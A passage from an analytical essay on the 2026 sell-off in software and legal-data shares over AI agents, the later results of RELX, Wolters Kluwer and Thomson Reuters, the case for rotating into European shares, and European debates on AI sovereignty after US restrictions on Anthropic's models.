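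Some investors had been waiting for a reason to sell, as Olson suggested, and others had bet on a fall. Hedge funds had made $24 billion by early February from short selling software companies, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back at a lower price. Dubach also cites Mark Murphy of JP Morgan, who said that computer programs were selling whole baskets of shares and funds were cutting many positions at once to reduce their risk. The iShares software fund had its busiest trading day in 25 years. Selling of this kind hits every company in the basket, whether or not AI threatens it, and prices should recover once it stops. This selling is the best evidence that part of the fall was temporary.

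Pejic saw Bitcoin's fall in the same week as a sign of pure mood. No AI agent competes with Bitcoin, so its fall suggests that investors were selling anything risky. Pejic called the panic overblown for this reason, while agreeing that AI companies were moving into the software business. But Pejic dated the shock to the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February, two days after the worst losses at the European data companies. A general dislike of risk fits the later part of the week better than that Tuesday.

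ABN AMRO, by contrast, noticed that the VIX, an index of how much movement options traders expect in American shares, hardly changed. It would normally jump in a general panic. Investors were selling shares in particular industries, while energy, financial and consumer goods companies held up well. That looks like a judgement about the industries they sold out of, even if it was a hasty one.

### Results and share prices since February

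None of the three large legal publishers suffered a visible loss of business in 2026. RELX's revenue grew by 7% in the first nine months, excluding currency movements and acquisitions, the same rate that its *Trading Update* (2025) gave for the same period of 2025. RELX's profit grew faster than its revenue, by 9% in the first half.

RELX's legal division matters more than the total because the plug-in was supposed to threaten it. Growth at LexisNexis rose from 9% in 2025 to 10% in the first half of 2026, the fastest in its history, according to Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis posts fastest growth in its history, powered by AI products*. The division's operating profit rose 13% to £208 million. Matt Dorset, an analyst at the investment manager Quilter Cheviot, said in Quilter's *Relx brushes off 'SaaSpocalypse' with good first half as derating looks overdone* (2026) that growth had also reached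 6% in scientific publishing, the other division that investors thought at risk. AI products contributed to the faster growth in both divisions. Of all the results, this most favours the view that the sell-off was a panic, because AI was expected to hurt these divisions.

Wolters Kluwer's results were steady but less impressive. In the first quarter of 2026, it reported growth of 5% on the same kind of measure (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), down from 6% in the first nine months of 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, 2025). Most of the difference came from printed books, which took 1.3 percentage points off growth, compared with 0.5 points before. Without that effect, growth would have been 6.3%, compared with 6.5% before. Growth in cloud software, where a loss of customers to AI agents would probably show first, slipped from 15% to 14%, a change too small to mean much. In November, Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced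 that growth for the first nine months of the year was back at 6%.

Thomson Reuters, the company with the most to lose from legal AI, reported that its revenue rose 10% in the third quarter and its revenue from legal customers rose 9% (Thomson Reuters, 2026). It now expects growth of 8.5% to 9% for the whole year, which trend.at reported as an increase from about 8%. The improvement is smaller than it seems because the new forecast leaves out the print business, a majority of which Thomson Reuters had sold, and the forecast for the three main divisions stayed the same.

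Of these figures, subscription income best indicates whether customers are staying. At Thomson Reuters, recurring revenue, which is mostly subscriptions, made up 88% of the total and grew by 8% in the third quarter, excluding currency effects and acquisitions. At Wolters Kluwer, it made up 85% and grew by 7% in the first quarter, the same rate as in the first nine months of 2025. Large numbers of cancellations would have reduced these figures. But recurring revenue doesn't measure the share of customers who renew their contracts. If 5% of customers leave and the rest pay 13% more, revenue still grows by about 7%. Since price increases made up so much of the software industry's growth, steady revenue can hide the early stages of a decline, and contracts that run for several years delay the evidence further.

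Share prices give more mixed evidence. RELX shares stood at 2,954 pence on 22 October, about 45% above their February low but still 30% below their record of February 2025. Part of the recovery came after RELX published good half-year results on 23 July. Its market value was £43 billion the day before (RELX, 2026) and almost £52 billion by 22 October. Investors seem to have expected worse results, which supports the view that the sell-off was a panic, though a rising market may also have lifted the shares.

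Wolters Kluwer has recovered in much the same way. Analist.nl's *Aandeel Wolters Kluwer* listed its share at €91.16 in early November 2026, 63% above a low of €55.82. The company had kept growing at the same rate, but its share was still 17% below the €110.15 that RTTNews had reported a year earlier, on the day of the 2025 nine-month results. Drimble's *Wolters Kluwer legt solide kwartaalrapport voor* (2026) carried a Belgian report that the new results had reassured investors and the recovery was continuing.

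At both companies, the part of the fall that investors have reversed looks like panic, but the rest so far looks like a repricing, because investors now pay less for the same growth. They may be wrong again, but after nine months and several good sets of results, it is harder to explain the remaining gap as panic in February.

Thomson Reuters fits neither reading neatly. Its Canadian shares were still about 15% down for the year on 11 November, when it announced that it would buy back up to $500 million of them. They had fallen again after the third-quarter results, even though revenue was up. BNN Bloomberg's *Thomson Reuters unveils US$500 million share buyback plan* (2026) said some investors now worried about the cost of AI, a concern that had also hurt software firms, Alphabet and Amazon. The fear had shifted since February from losing customers to the expense of keeping them.

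The company's accounts give that second fear only limited support. The cash left after running the business and investing in it fell 23% in the third quarter, partly because investment rose. Operating profit fell 22%, but mainly because the previous year's figure included a one-off gain from selling a stake in another business. The company's preferred measure of profit, which leaves out such gains and the cost of writing off software, rose 10%, in line with revenue. If AI does reduce these companies' profits, higher costs may do so sooner than the loss of customers that February's sellers feared.

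Strong sales at Anthropic would not show that the publishers were losing out. LexisNexis agreed in February to build Anthropic's legal plug-in into its own product, so a law firm that spends more with LexisNexis may increase both companies' revenue.

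## The case for European shares

After the sell-off, some investors argued for buying the European shares that had not crashed. As Fio banka had noted, European indices contain less technology than American ones. They also contain more banks, miners, energy companies and industrial firms, whose shares could rise if investors selling software shares bought them instead.

### How the rotation should work

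The first part of the argument is that a European index can do better than an American one when technology shares fall, even if investors move no money to Europe. Technology makes up roughly a third of the S&P 500 and roughly a tenth of the STOXX Europe 600. If technology shares fall 10% and all others rise 2%, the American index loses 2% and the European one gains 0.8%.

The second part depends on what the sellers do next. If they buy shares in banks and miners, those prices will rise, but American investors leaving software can buy banks and miners at home instead of in Europe. On 4 February, 92 companies in the S&P 500 reached record highs, the most since November 2024. FxPro's *Accelerated US stocks rotation* counted 27 manufacturers, 15 financial companies and 10 energy companies among them.

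Several of the German bankers who commented that month saw opportunities outside Europe. On 9 February, the weekly outlook from Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, quoted Martin Zurek of Weberbank, who thought it a good sign that other industries had gained while technology fell (Deutsche Börse, 2026). Ulrich Stephan of Deutsche Bank pointed to emerging markets, where investors looking for alternatives to American assets had already put more than $39 billion into share funds that year. Helaba expected Germany's DAX index to end the year at 25,000 points, only about 1% above its level at the time.

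A week later, Deutsche Börse (2026) quoted Robert Halver of Baader Bank, who saw a comeback for "old economy" companies that reliably produce cash. This is the rotation argument, but Halver was describing the American market. In the same outlook, Markus Leistner of DZ Bank said there seemed to be hardly any safe haven left.

In mid-February, the fund manager Federated Hermes (2026) wrote that the fall in American technology shares had helped European and Asian markets extend their lead over the United States. FE fundinfo's *Weekly market update* reported that more than $20 billion had flowed into European shares in the first two weeks of February as investors moved out of American technology shares. Semafor's *Investors pivot to European stocks amid US uncertainty* (2026) reported that investment in European shares had reached a record by 20 February.

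Most of these firms earn more when clients act on such advice. Brokers and exchanges charge for trades, and moving from one group of shares to another takes at least two, a sale and a purchase. Fund managers usually charge a percentage of the money they look after, so they earn more if clients move money to them. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and Helaba's forecast was hardly a sales pitch. It has so far been too cautious, since the DAX closed at 25,917 on 4 December.

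### €100 billion lost and €100 billion gained

The French research firm AlphaValue had been keeping a list of European companies that investors were selling because of AI. AlphaValue's *A Jolly Nasty Mess Is Unfolding* compared this list with two sectors that had done well. Its prices are from the close on "04-02", which for a French firm means 4 February, the day after RELX's shares crashed. Each group's value and its percentage change since the start of the year are enough to estimate how much value it had gained or lost.

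| Group | Value on 4 February | Change since 1 January | Implied value on 1 January | Implied gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 companies hurt by AI fears | €630 billion | −14% | €733 billion | −€103 billion |
| Metals | €640 billion | +19% | €538 billion | +€102 billion |
| Banks | €2,200 billion | +7% | €2,056 billion | +€144 billion |

The first loss is a rough figure because the 14% is an equal-weighted average, which counts the smallest company on the list as much as the largest. If a company worth €90 billion falls 4% and one worth €10 billion falls 24%, the average fall is 14%, but shareholders lose only €6 billion out of €100 billion. The true loss can also be larger than the estimate. SAP had lost about a fifth of its value since the start of the year, according to XTB's *AI disruption dominates markets, as gold and silver continue to recover* (2026). If SAP is on the list,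 its size pushes the true loss up.

The near-perfect match in the table between the €100 billion lost by software and data companies and the amount gained by miners is a coincidence. Market values can rise by far more than investors spend on shares. If 1% of a bank's shares change hands at a price 7% higher than before, the whole bank is worth 7% more, although buyers have spent only a small fraction of the increase. The $20 billion that FE fundinfo reported for all European shares is far less than the €144 billion that the banks alone had gained.

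AlphaValue noted that the losses might not matter next to the gains in metals and banks, but it warned that the damage was spreading to sectors that investors had considered safe, such as semiconductors. It also found 25 European companies that investors expected to benefit from AI, and their shares had risen 18%. Some of the money leaving the falling shares may therefore have gone into other AI shares rather than out of technology and into banks.

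### Other reasons for the gains

The swings in European mining shares in early February seem to have had more to do with gold than with investors moving out of data companies. On 2 February, the Monday after Anthropic released the plug-ins, miners were among the biggest losers in Europe. Taborda (2026), in *European Stocks Kick Off February in the Red*, connected this with the nomination of Kevin Warsh to lead the US central bank, which investors expected to mean stricter monetary policy. On Tuesday, when RELX and LSEG crashed, miners were among the best performers. Viewed alone, that day looks like a rotation from data companies into miners, but Trading Economics' *European Stocks Slip From Record Highs* attributed the miners' gains to a rebound in gold and silver after a historic two-day fall.

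The miners probably made most of their 19% gain in January, before the plug-ins existed. Software shares were already falling then, so AI could have played a part. XTB, a broker, expected investors to keep buying "real assets" such as commodities while AI disrupted other businesses. That is a plausible link between mining and software shares, but a forecast of future demand can't explain an earlier rise.

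Banks are an even weaker example. Schroders' *Monthly markets review* (2026) reported that eurozone financial shares did worse than the rest of the market in February because investors worried about what AI would do to businesses such as wealth management. Newsquawk's *European bourses slip as AI concerns hit European Banks* described a day when banks pulled the market down for the same reason, while utilities and materials companies rose. Bank shares did very well later in the year, but they did not reliably protect investors from AI fears in February.

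Investors had also started moving money to Europe long before February, so the AI sell-off may have sped up this movement but can't have started it. Semafor noted that European funds had taken in money steadily for 12 months, after years of withdrawals, as pessimism about the European economy faded. European Business Magazine's *Why Investors Are Pouring Record Sums Into European Stocks* mentioned German defence spending, a surge in factory orders and lower inflation. For Britain, FE fundinfo pointed to cheap shares and a record budget surplus in January.

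### The European companies that fell

One objection to buying European shares is that the sell-off hit Europe first and hard. RELX and Wolters Kluwer were among the biggest losers on 3 February, when European media shares fell more than 5%, their steepest drop since March 2020, and the French advertising group Publicis lost nearly 9%. An index's technology weight understates its exposure to AI disruption because publishers such as RELX count as media companies, so a buyer who chose Europe for its low share of technology could have ended up with more threatened companies than expected.

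A supporter of the rotation can reply that AlphaValue's 29 companies were together worth less than a third as much as Europe's banks, so a 5% rise in the banks was enough to cover the whole €103 billion. The wider market also held up on 11 February. Cherian reported that morning that Dassault Systèmes was down nearly 20%, on course for its biggest one-day fall on record, after disappointing sales and a weak forecast. The STOXX Europe 600 was down only 0.16% at the time, and Joaquim (2026) noted in *European Stocks Ease from Records* that it reached a record high later that day.

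The reply works for someone who owns the whole index, but not for the owners of Dassault or RELX, or for a fund that bought such companies for their steady growth.

### Returns in Europe and the United States

In February, markets moved in the direction implied by the rotation argument. Schroders put the S&P 500's return at −0.8%, while eurozone and British shares rose. Worldwide, "value" shares, which are cheap relative to profits or assets, gained 2.9%, and shares in fast-growing companies lost 1.6%. But the same pattern appeared within the United States. According to S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026), the Dow Jones gained 0.2% and the Russell 2000 index of smaller companies gained 0.7%.

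The largest gains were in Asia. Japan's TOPIX index returned 10.5%, helped by an election result that investors liked. Shares in the rest of Asia rose 5.9%, led by makers of chips and other technology hardware. The gains in these markets suggest that investors were not mainly trying to get away from AI.

The comparison over the rest of the year depends heavily on the date chosen. The table uses index levels without dividends, each in its own currency. Europe's starting level of about 595 points is estimated from the STOXX Europe 600's level of 618 on 12 February and its 3.8% gain for the year to that date, as given by Federated Hermes.

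| Gain since the start of 2026 | 10 August | 20 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOXX Europe 600 | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| S&P 500 | 13% | 1% | 6.6% |

The August figures come from *EJFQ信析丨經濟樂觀估值低 歐股發力追落後* (2026), in the Hong Kong business daily 信報. It put the European index at 660 points and the S&P 500 3.18% away from JPMorgan's year-end target of 8,000, which implies a level of about 7,753. American shares were still slightly ahead for the year six months after the sell-off. The later figures for the S&P 500 use the starting level implied by ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) and the closing price in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

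Europe took the lead because American shares fell in the autumn. From 10 August to 4 December, the STOXX Europe 600 lost about 0.5% and the S&P 500 about 6%. The European index did better, but an investor who bought it in August has made nothing from it except dividends. An investor who bought it on 12 February has gained about 6%.

The rotation was easier to see over shorter periods. ION Analytics found during the summer that the Nasdaq 100 had fallen about 6.7% from its early June high, while the STOXX Europe 600 had risen 2.6%. In mid-October, European shares gained 2.1% in a week and were on course for their biggest weekly lead over the S&P 500 since April 2025. *欧洲股市表现领先美股 受益于投资者撤出AI交易* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网, attributed this to investors leaving AI shares and to good company results.

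But AI also drove European shares up. In August, *Europe's hot stock markets are creating a buzz among investors* (Jaisinghani, 2026) reported that the chip-machine maker ASML and the chip maker Infineon had risen more than 60% since January and were among the biggest contributors to the index's gain. Banks had risen 22%, and investors were using bank and industrial shares as a shelter when AI shares swung wildly. The index therefore benefited from both enthusiasm for AI and the wish to avoid it, and its overall gain doesn't show how much each contributed.

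Better economic news and higher profits explain at least part of the rise. European companies were reporting profit growth of 17%, their best in four years, compared with earlier forecasts of around 5% for 2026. 信報 compared Europe's performance relative to the S&P 500 with the gap between the two economies' "surprise indices", which measure whether economic data are better or worse than forecasters expected. The correlation for the year was 0.841, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Two series that move in the same general direction for seven months can easily have a high correlation, so this doesn't prove that economic news caused Europe's lead, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole lead to AI.

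### The November fall

On 16 November, JPMorgan strategists led by Mislav Matejka said the nervous period since early October was over. They expected European shares to reach new highs late in the year or early in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *摩根大通策略师：预计欧洲企业2027年利润增长10%及以上* (2026).

The next day, the STOXX Europe 600 lost 1.75%, its worst fall since 20 March. Investors had begun to doubt that the huge spending on AI would pay off. *Evropské burzy prudce padly. Obavy z AI zasáhly i průmysl*, a report on the Czech site Moravskoslezské novinky, put the fall in technology shares at 3.9% and in ASML at 5.3%. It also described losses at industrial companies that supply data centres, including 3.1% at Siemens Energy and 1.4% at Legrand, a French maker of electrical equipment.

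The industrial losses complicate the rotation argument. Part of the growth at companies like Siemens Energy comes from data-centre orders, which will shrink if technology companies cut their spending. These companies looked like an alternative to software in February because AI agents can't replace electrical transformers. But an investor who moved from SAP to Siemens Energy to avoid competition from AI took on the risk that AI would earn too little to sustain spending on data centres.

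AI was only one cause of the fall on 17 November. The United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Deutsche Bank lost 6% after journalists reported on leaked documents about its past dealings with risky clients. Good results from Nvidia that evening helped technology shares recover a little on the Wednesday, but falling copper prices then pulled down mining shares, and the index hardly moved.

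European shares fell even more sharply on Friday 20 November. The Stoxx Europe 600 lost 2% and the DAX 2.6%, again because of doubts about the return on AI spending, according to Haberler's *Yapay zeka endişesi Avrupa borsalarını vurdu; Stoxx Europe 600 yüzde 2 düştü* (2026). European shares had lost about 5.5% in four days. The American market had fallen further from its peak, with the S&P 500 finishing that week more than 10% below its October record, according to Associated Press' *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026).

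Losses also varied within Europe. On 25 November, ASML and Infineon each fell about 6% and the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of 50 large eurozone companies, lost 1.83%, while London's FTSE 100, which has few technology companies, lost only 0.38%. APA's *Leitbörsen Europas schließen mit starkem Minus* (2026) also mentioned new American tariffs on goods from the EU, which would hurt eurozone exporters more than British ones. Investors who buy European shares to avoid AI may therefore get quite different exposure depending on the index.

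Some of the strongest evidence for this argument came on 4 December. Reports that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, together with trouble at Nvidia, sent American technology shares down more than 3.8% and the S&P 500 down 1.47%, while the STOXX Europe 600 closed unchanged. Safa's *أسهم أوروبا تصعد لأسبوع ثان على التوالي مع تحول المستثمرين لأسواق المنطقة* (2026) described investors moving to Europe to escape the American sell-off. European chip companies fell, but SAP gained 2% and Capgemini 4%, after both had been among the stocks hit in February. If AI companies are struggling to sell their products, the software those products were meant to replace looks safer.

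Even so, more American shares rose than fell that day (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026), so investors could again avoid the losses in AI stocks without leaving the United States. European banks, one of the supposed refuges, fell 1.3%. Over the two weeks from 20 November, the S&P 500 recovered 5.6%, slightly more than the European index's 4.9%.

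Banks were still recommending European shares in December. Reuters' *Citigroup sees further gains for European equities despite uncertain outlook* (2026) reported that Citigroup expected the STOXX Europe 600 to reach 730 by the end of 2027, 11% above its level at the time. The bank had also become more positive about some sectors, including European technology, whose small share of the European market had made Europe attractive in February.

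### Shareholders and the European economy

The €144 billion rise in the value of Europe's banks made their owners richer on paper, but the banks received none of that money. Owners who sold at the higher prices were paid by the buyers. A company benefits directly only when it issues new shares. To raise €1 billion at €50 a share, it must issue 20 million shares. If the price rises 7% to €53.50, it needs to issue only about 18.7 million, so the existing owners give up a slightly smaller part of the company. If the price instead falls 14% to €43, it must issue about 23.3 million. A rotation therefore makes it somewhat cheaper for a bank or mining company to raise money and more expensive for a software company.

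Whether the economy gains depends on what the company does with the money. A factory in Germany adds to German output and jobs, while a London-listed company's mine in Chile adds very little in Britain. Many large European companies earn much of their income abroad, so their shares can rise without any improvement at home. Europeans also own American shares, directly or through pension funds, and lose money when Wall Street falls, even if the STOXX Europe 600 falls less.

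Schroders reported a strong February for British shares, helped by the rotation away from AI, with healthcare and mining companies among the biggest gainers. Shares did well despite a weak economy, which had grown only 0.1% in the last quarter of 2025. In February the Bank of England also cut its growth forecasts for the next two years and raised its unemployment forecast.

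## The case for European software and AI models

Higher prices for bank and mining shares don't make Europe less dependent on American software. Some commentators cared more about that dependence than about share prices, and hoped that trouble at the American companies would give European suppliers an opening. Merritt, who founded the think tank Friends of Europe, had already suggested in October 2025, in *How Europe's AI tortoise might overtake the US hare*, that American investors had overreached so badly in AI that a crash might let Europe catch up. Merritt was less sure that Europe could produce a coherent strategy for that moment.

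### An argument about a different crash

In December 2025 the Financial Times published a fuller version, *Europe must be ready when the AI bubble bursts* (2025), by Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who now works at Stanford University. Within weeks, Angelini's *La «bolla dell'AI» può scoppiare. E per l'Ue può essere un'occasione* (2025) ("The 'AI bubble' could burst. And for the EU it could be an opportunity") summarised the idea for Italian readers in the daily Corriere della Sera.

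Schaake argued that the American way of building AI, with ever larger data centres and more money, cannot last. When the correction comes, share prices will fall, engineers will be looking for work, and customers will ask whether they need the most expensive and least transparent systems. Europe could then offer them more specialised ones. A German carmaker could use a system trained on good engineering data to predict when machines need maintenance, and doesn't need a chatbot trained on the whole internet. A Dutch hospital needs diagnostic tools that meet medical standards.

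Europe would have to prepare for this. Schaake wanted the EU to act before new dependencies on American suppliers took hold. She called for more research funding, faster visas for engineers, more publicly controlled computing capacity, and a single European capital market that would make it easier for savings in one member state to fund start-ups in another.

Schaake expected a crash in which AI companies disappointed, but in February 2026 investors sold shares in software companies largely because AI seemed to work too well. Anthropic looked stronger afterwards, and there was no wave of unemployed AI engineers for Europe to hire. The share price falls of November, when investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off, were closer to Schaake's scenario.

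Even the right kind of crash might not help Europe. IEP Bocconi's *The AI Boom Is America's Bubble and Europe's Problem* pointed out that data centres don't disappear when their owners' shares fall. The United States could go on using the buildings and chips, while Europe would suffer financial losses and lower trade without much infrastructure to fall back on. Even the little it has might not survive, because only the strongest businesses come through that kind of correction.

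*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario published in June 2026, goes further and treats the talk of a bubble as one of Europe's mistakes. It describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many people in August 2025, and how sceptics in Brussels took this as proof that AI had hit a ceiling. Over the following months, agents that write software, the technology behind Claude Cowork, became good enough to do much of the work at American start-ups. On this reading, Europeans who were waiting for AI to fail were unprepared for this progress.

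Seven weeks after the sell-off, Hullin and Schwab (2026) of the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung argued in *Why Europe could benefit from the end of the AI hype* that the greatest risk was that Europe would copy the bubble late and on other people's terms. They wanted Europe to set priorities instead of subsidising size and speed.

### How cheaper software loosens the tie to American suppliers

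The February sell-off supports a different argument for European suppliers, one that doesn't depend on a crash. If agents make business software cheaper to write and replace, customers are less tied to their current suppliers, most of which are American.

Arthur Mensch of Mistral made this case during the sell-off, when he forecast that AI would replace more than half of the software that companies buy. As an example, he told CNBC that Mistral and its customers could now build a complete program for purchasing or supply-chain management in a couple of days, whereas five years earlier a customer would have needed to rent a specialised product, according to ITPro's *AI is making us able to develop software*. Briefly's *Mistral CEO* reports that he called the change a great opportunity for Mistral and said that more than 100 corporate customers were coming to it, some wanting to modernise their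 IT systems.

Suppose the firm that pays €60,000 a year for 100 seats has an American supplier, and a European rival offers an equally good program for €50,000 a year. Moving the data, rebuilding the connections to other programs and retraining the staff would cost a one-time €80,000. The firm would need eight years to earn that back, so it stays with the American supplier. If agents can do most of this work and cut the cost to €20,000, the firm would earn it back in two years.

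In the same example, a switching cost of €80,000 over a five-year contract lets the American company charge up to €16,000 a year more than its rival before the customer gains by leaving. If the switching cost is €20,000, it can charge only €4,000 a year more. The European company then has a chance to win the customer, but the American one can prevent this by lowering its annual price from €60,000 to just under €54,000. The customer would save €6,000 a year, and the European supplier would get nothing.

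Lower switching costs also make it easier for customers to leave European companies such as SAP, as well as American ones such as Salesforce. A customer that moves to a European start-up this year can move to an American one next year.

There are limits to how far the costs will fall. Mensch himself said that customers need the right infrastructure to connect their internal data to AI, and that systems of record would stay. When Klarna replaced Salesforce and Workday, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, asked what would become of Klarna's "institutional memory". Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business and sells computing capacity to many established software companies, called much of the fear overblown. He thought those companies were well placed to win the new business, provided they kept innovating. Fortune (2026) noted on 10 February that software shares had also fallen at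 various times over the previous two years on fears that customers would write their own replacements.

The larger difficulty for the European case is that the new software may still depend on American suppliers. A company that uses Claude to write its own substitute for Salesforce and runs it on Amazon's computers has exchanged one American supplier for two. The EU already depends on foreign countries for 70% of its cloud computing, according to official European figures cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) describes a European Commission report that found the EU's five largest cloud providers were all American. Cheaper software makes companies less dependent on Salesforce, but Europe as a whole becomes less dependent only if the model and the computers are also under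 European control.

### American policy and the June withdrawal

This became a political cause in 2026 mainly for reasons unrelated to the sell-off: decisions by the US government and European worries about what it might do next.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came first. As Juijn and colleagues recount it, Anthropic's contract with the US military barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to renegotiate these limits, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon threatened to force the company to cooperate, but then instead declared it a "supply-chain risk", a label normally kept for firms that the government thinks a hostile power has compromised. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the label in September, a month after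 a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional.

If the American government was treating Anthropic as an enemy, perhaps Europe could offer it a home. In a scene set in February, *Europe 2031* has a European Commission official ask a friend in California what that would take. The friend says it won't happen because the people at Anthropic are patriots who want America to win, then suggests Europe could try scrapping copyright rules and job protection. The exchange is fictional and isn't evidence of a real negotiation.

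On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all users, including Americans. Allison and Rugova (2026) explained in *Fable Follies Sharpen Europe's Sovereignty Conundrum* that the government feared people could manipulate Fable into giving away dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding about a narrow technical weakness. Birchall (2026) suggested in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* that the order might have had more to do with the administration's hostility to Anthropic than with foreign users.

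Anthropic restored the models after the government approved new safeguards. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the restoration to 1 July, so the interruption lasted 19 days. It probably did little practical damage, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order and few companies can have built much on it. Allison and Rugova asked what would have happened if European companies had spent months building critical systems on it.

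In response to that possibility, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The European Commission acknowledged that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that measures against them should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*).

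The French AI and Digital Council published *Dependence Day?* (2026) on 15 June, three days after the order. The council feared that AI was changing from a mass-market product into a scarce resource controlled by a few companies. It called for public policies to support both the supply of European AI and the demand for it. It also called for enough computing power to develop European models, with a guarantee that American companies would not use all of it. The council saw a chance to attract engineers from abroad and wanted France and Europe to do their own research on the most advanced models.

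In its note, the council also accuses people who warn of existential risk from AI of helping to justify restricting access to models. That is a weak explanation of the June order, which concerned hacking, a danger the Commission also took seriously. If a European laboratory builds a model with the same abilities, European governments will have to decide who may use it, and they may exclude some users.

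Austria made the boldest proposal. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reported on 28 June that Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, had written to the Commission to suggest that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic" within its borders. Pröll offered legal certainty, market access, capital and a suitable set of values. The letter did not explain how the move would work, and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The restricted models were available again three days after the report.

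An office in Vienna would not have removed the American government's influence. Anthropic would still have needed American chips and a great deal of computing capacity, most of which is in the United States. Allison and Rugova also mention Washington's "extraterritorial policy toolkit", meaning its power to restrict American technology abroad.

### The Commission's plan of 3 June

The Commission had presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package nine days before the order. The package aims at digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or region to keep its digital services running without another state's permission. Nolan reported a target of €422 billion (about $490 billion) over ten years for chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. The Commission had not settled where the money would come from. By comparison, the four American technology giants planned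 to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

One of the two main laws in the package, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also sort public computing work into tiers. The most sensitive work would have to run on a fully European system, and less sensitive work would face fewer limits. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty requirement, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

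Whether 10% is too little depends on how good the European products are. Allison and Rugova point out that the strictest rules would apply to the work that most needs protection. If European models remain worse at finding and repairing weaknesses in software, a ministry that has to use them will be safe from an American order but easier for criminals to attack. *Europe 2031* illustrates this trade-off with a fictional episode set in 2027, in which organisations that switched early to European providers end up paying ransoms to hackers.

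### Europe's distance from the frontier

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Building one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the industry often measures computing capacity by the electricity those chips draw. The capacity figures below come from Juijn and colleagues, and the other figures come from Allison and Rugova, who took the count of models from Stanford University's AI Index.

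| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity, February 2026 | 20.3 gigawatts | 1.5 gigawatts |
| Share of the world's large clusters of AI chips | about 74% | just under 5% |
| Notable AI models in 2025 | 59 | a handful |
| Companies' electricity costs | 1 | about 2 |

China produced 35 notable models in 2025. The computing gap between the United States and Europe is also widening. *Europe 2031* shows 17.3 gigawatts in the United States and 1.4 in Europe for 2025, so by February the United States had added 3 gigawatts and Europe 0.1.

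Mistral is the only European company that most of these accounts treat as a serious developer of general-purpose models. It trails the leading American and Chinese companies, and Allison and Rugova found the gap widest in advanced reasoning and multi-step tasks. Agents like Cowork depend on those abilities, so a company weak in them is badly placed to take advantage of the sell-off.

Mistral's funding has grown quickly by European standards. In 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML. Juijn and colleagues describe that round as one-twentieth the size of OpenAI's. In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion, which valued the company at more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* called this the largest share sale ever by a European technology company. The four American giants spend the equivalent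 of €3 billion in about two days, at a rate of $650 billion a year.

Mistral's funding isn't all European either. South Korea's Samsung led the September round, and the investors included BlackRock, Nvidia and the investment arm of Salesforce. Minority shareholders don't control Mistral, and foreign investors provide capital that Europe can't raise at home. But a company that depends on American investors and American chips would have trouble expanding during an American crash, which is when Schaake expected the opportunity to come.

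The price of electricity matters less to a large data centre than the price of chips, although high energy prices are the obstacle politicians mention most readily. The Commission's report found that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. The EU wants to build "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including its cooling, a gigafactory draws 150 megawatts and uses about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 14 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 7, its electricity would cost an extra €92 million a year. That is a real handicap, but only about 2% of the cost of building the site. The Commission puts that cost at €4 billion to €5 billion or more, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), so Mistral's record €3 billion would not cover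 it.

### What *Europe 2031* asks for

*Europe 2031* became the best-known plea for more spending. Its eight authors are AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors. According to *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, it runs to 18,000 words and appeared on 11 June, the day before the American order. The timing must have helped it find readers.

In the story, Europe talks about sovereignty but gains no bargaining power. In 2029 a shortage of computing power leads the United States to ration its best AI by country. Most of Europe is put in the second tier, its allocation from American cloud companies is halved, and its economy starts to fall behind. By 2031 Europe has one strong source of leverage left, ASML, and Washington moves to seize the company.

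*Europe 2031* judges Europe's current response to be ten to a hundred times too small. It calls for "tens of gigawatts" of computing on European soil but gives no cost. At the gigafactory cost of €4 billion to €5 billion for 150 megawatts, one gigawatt would cost roughly €30 billion, and 20 gigawatts, the least that "tens" can mean, would cost about €600 billion. That is more than the Commission's whole €422 billion target, which also has to cover chip production and software.
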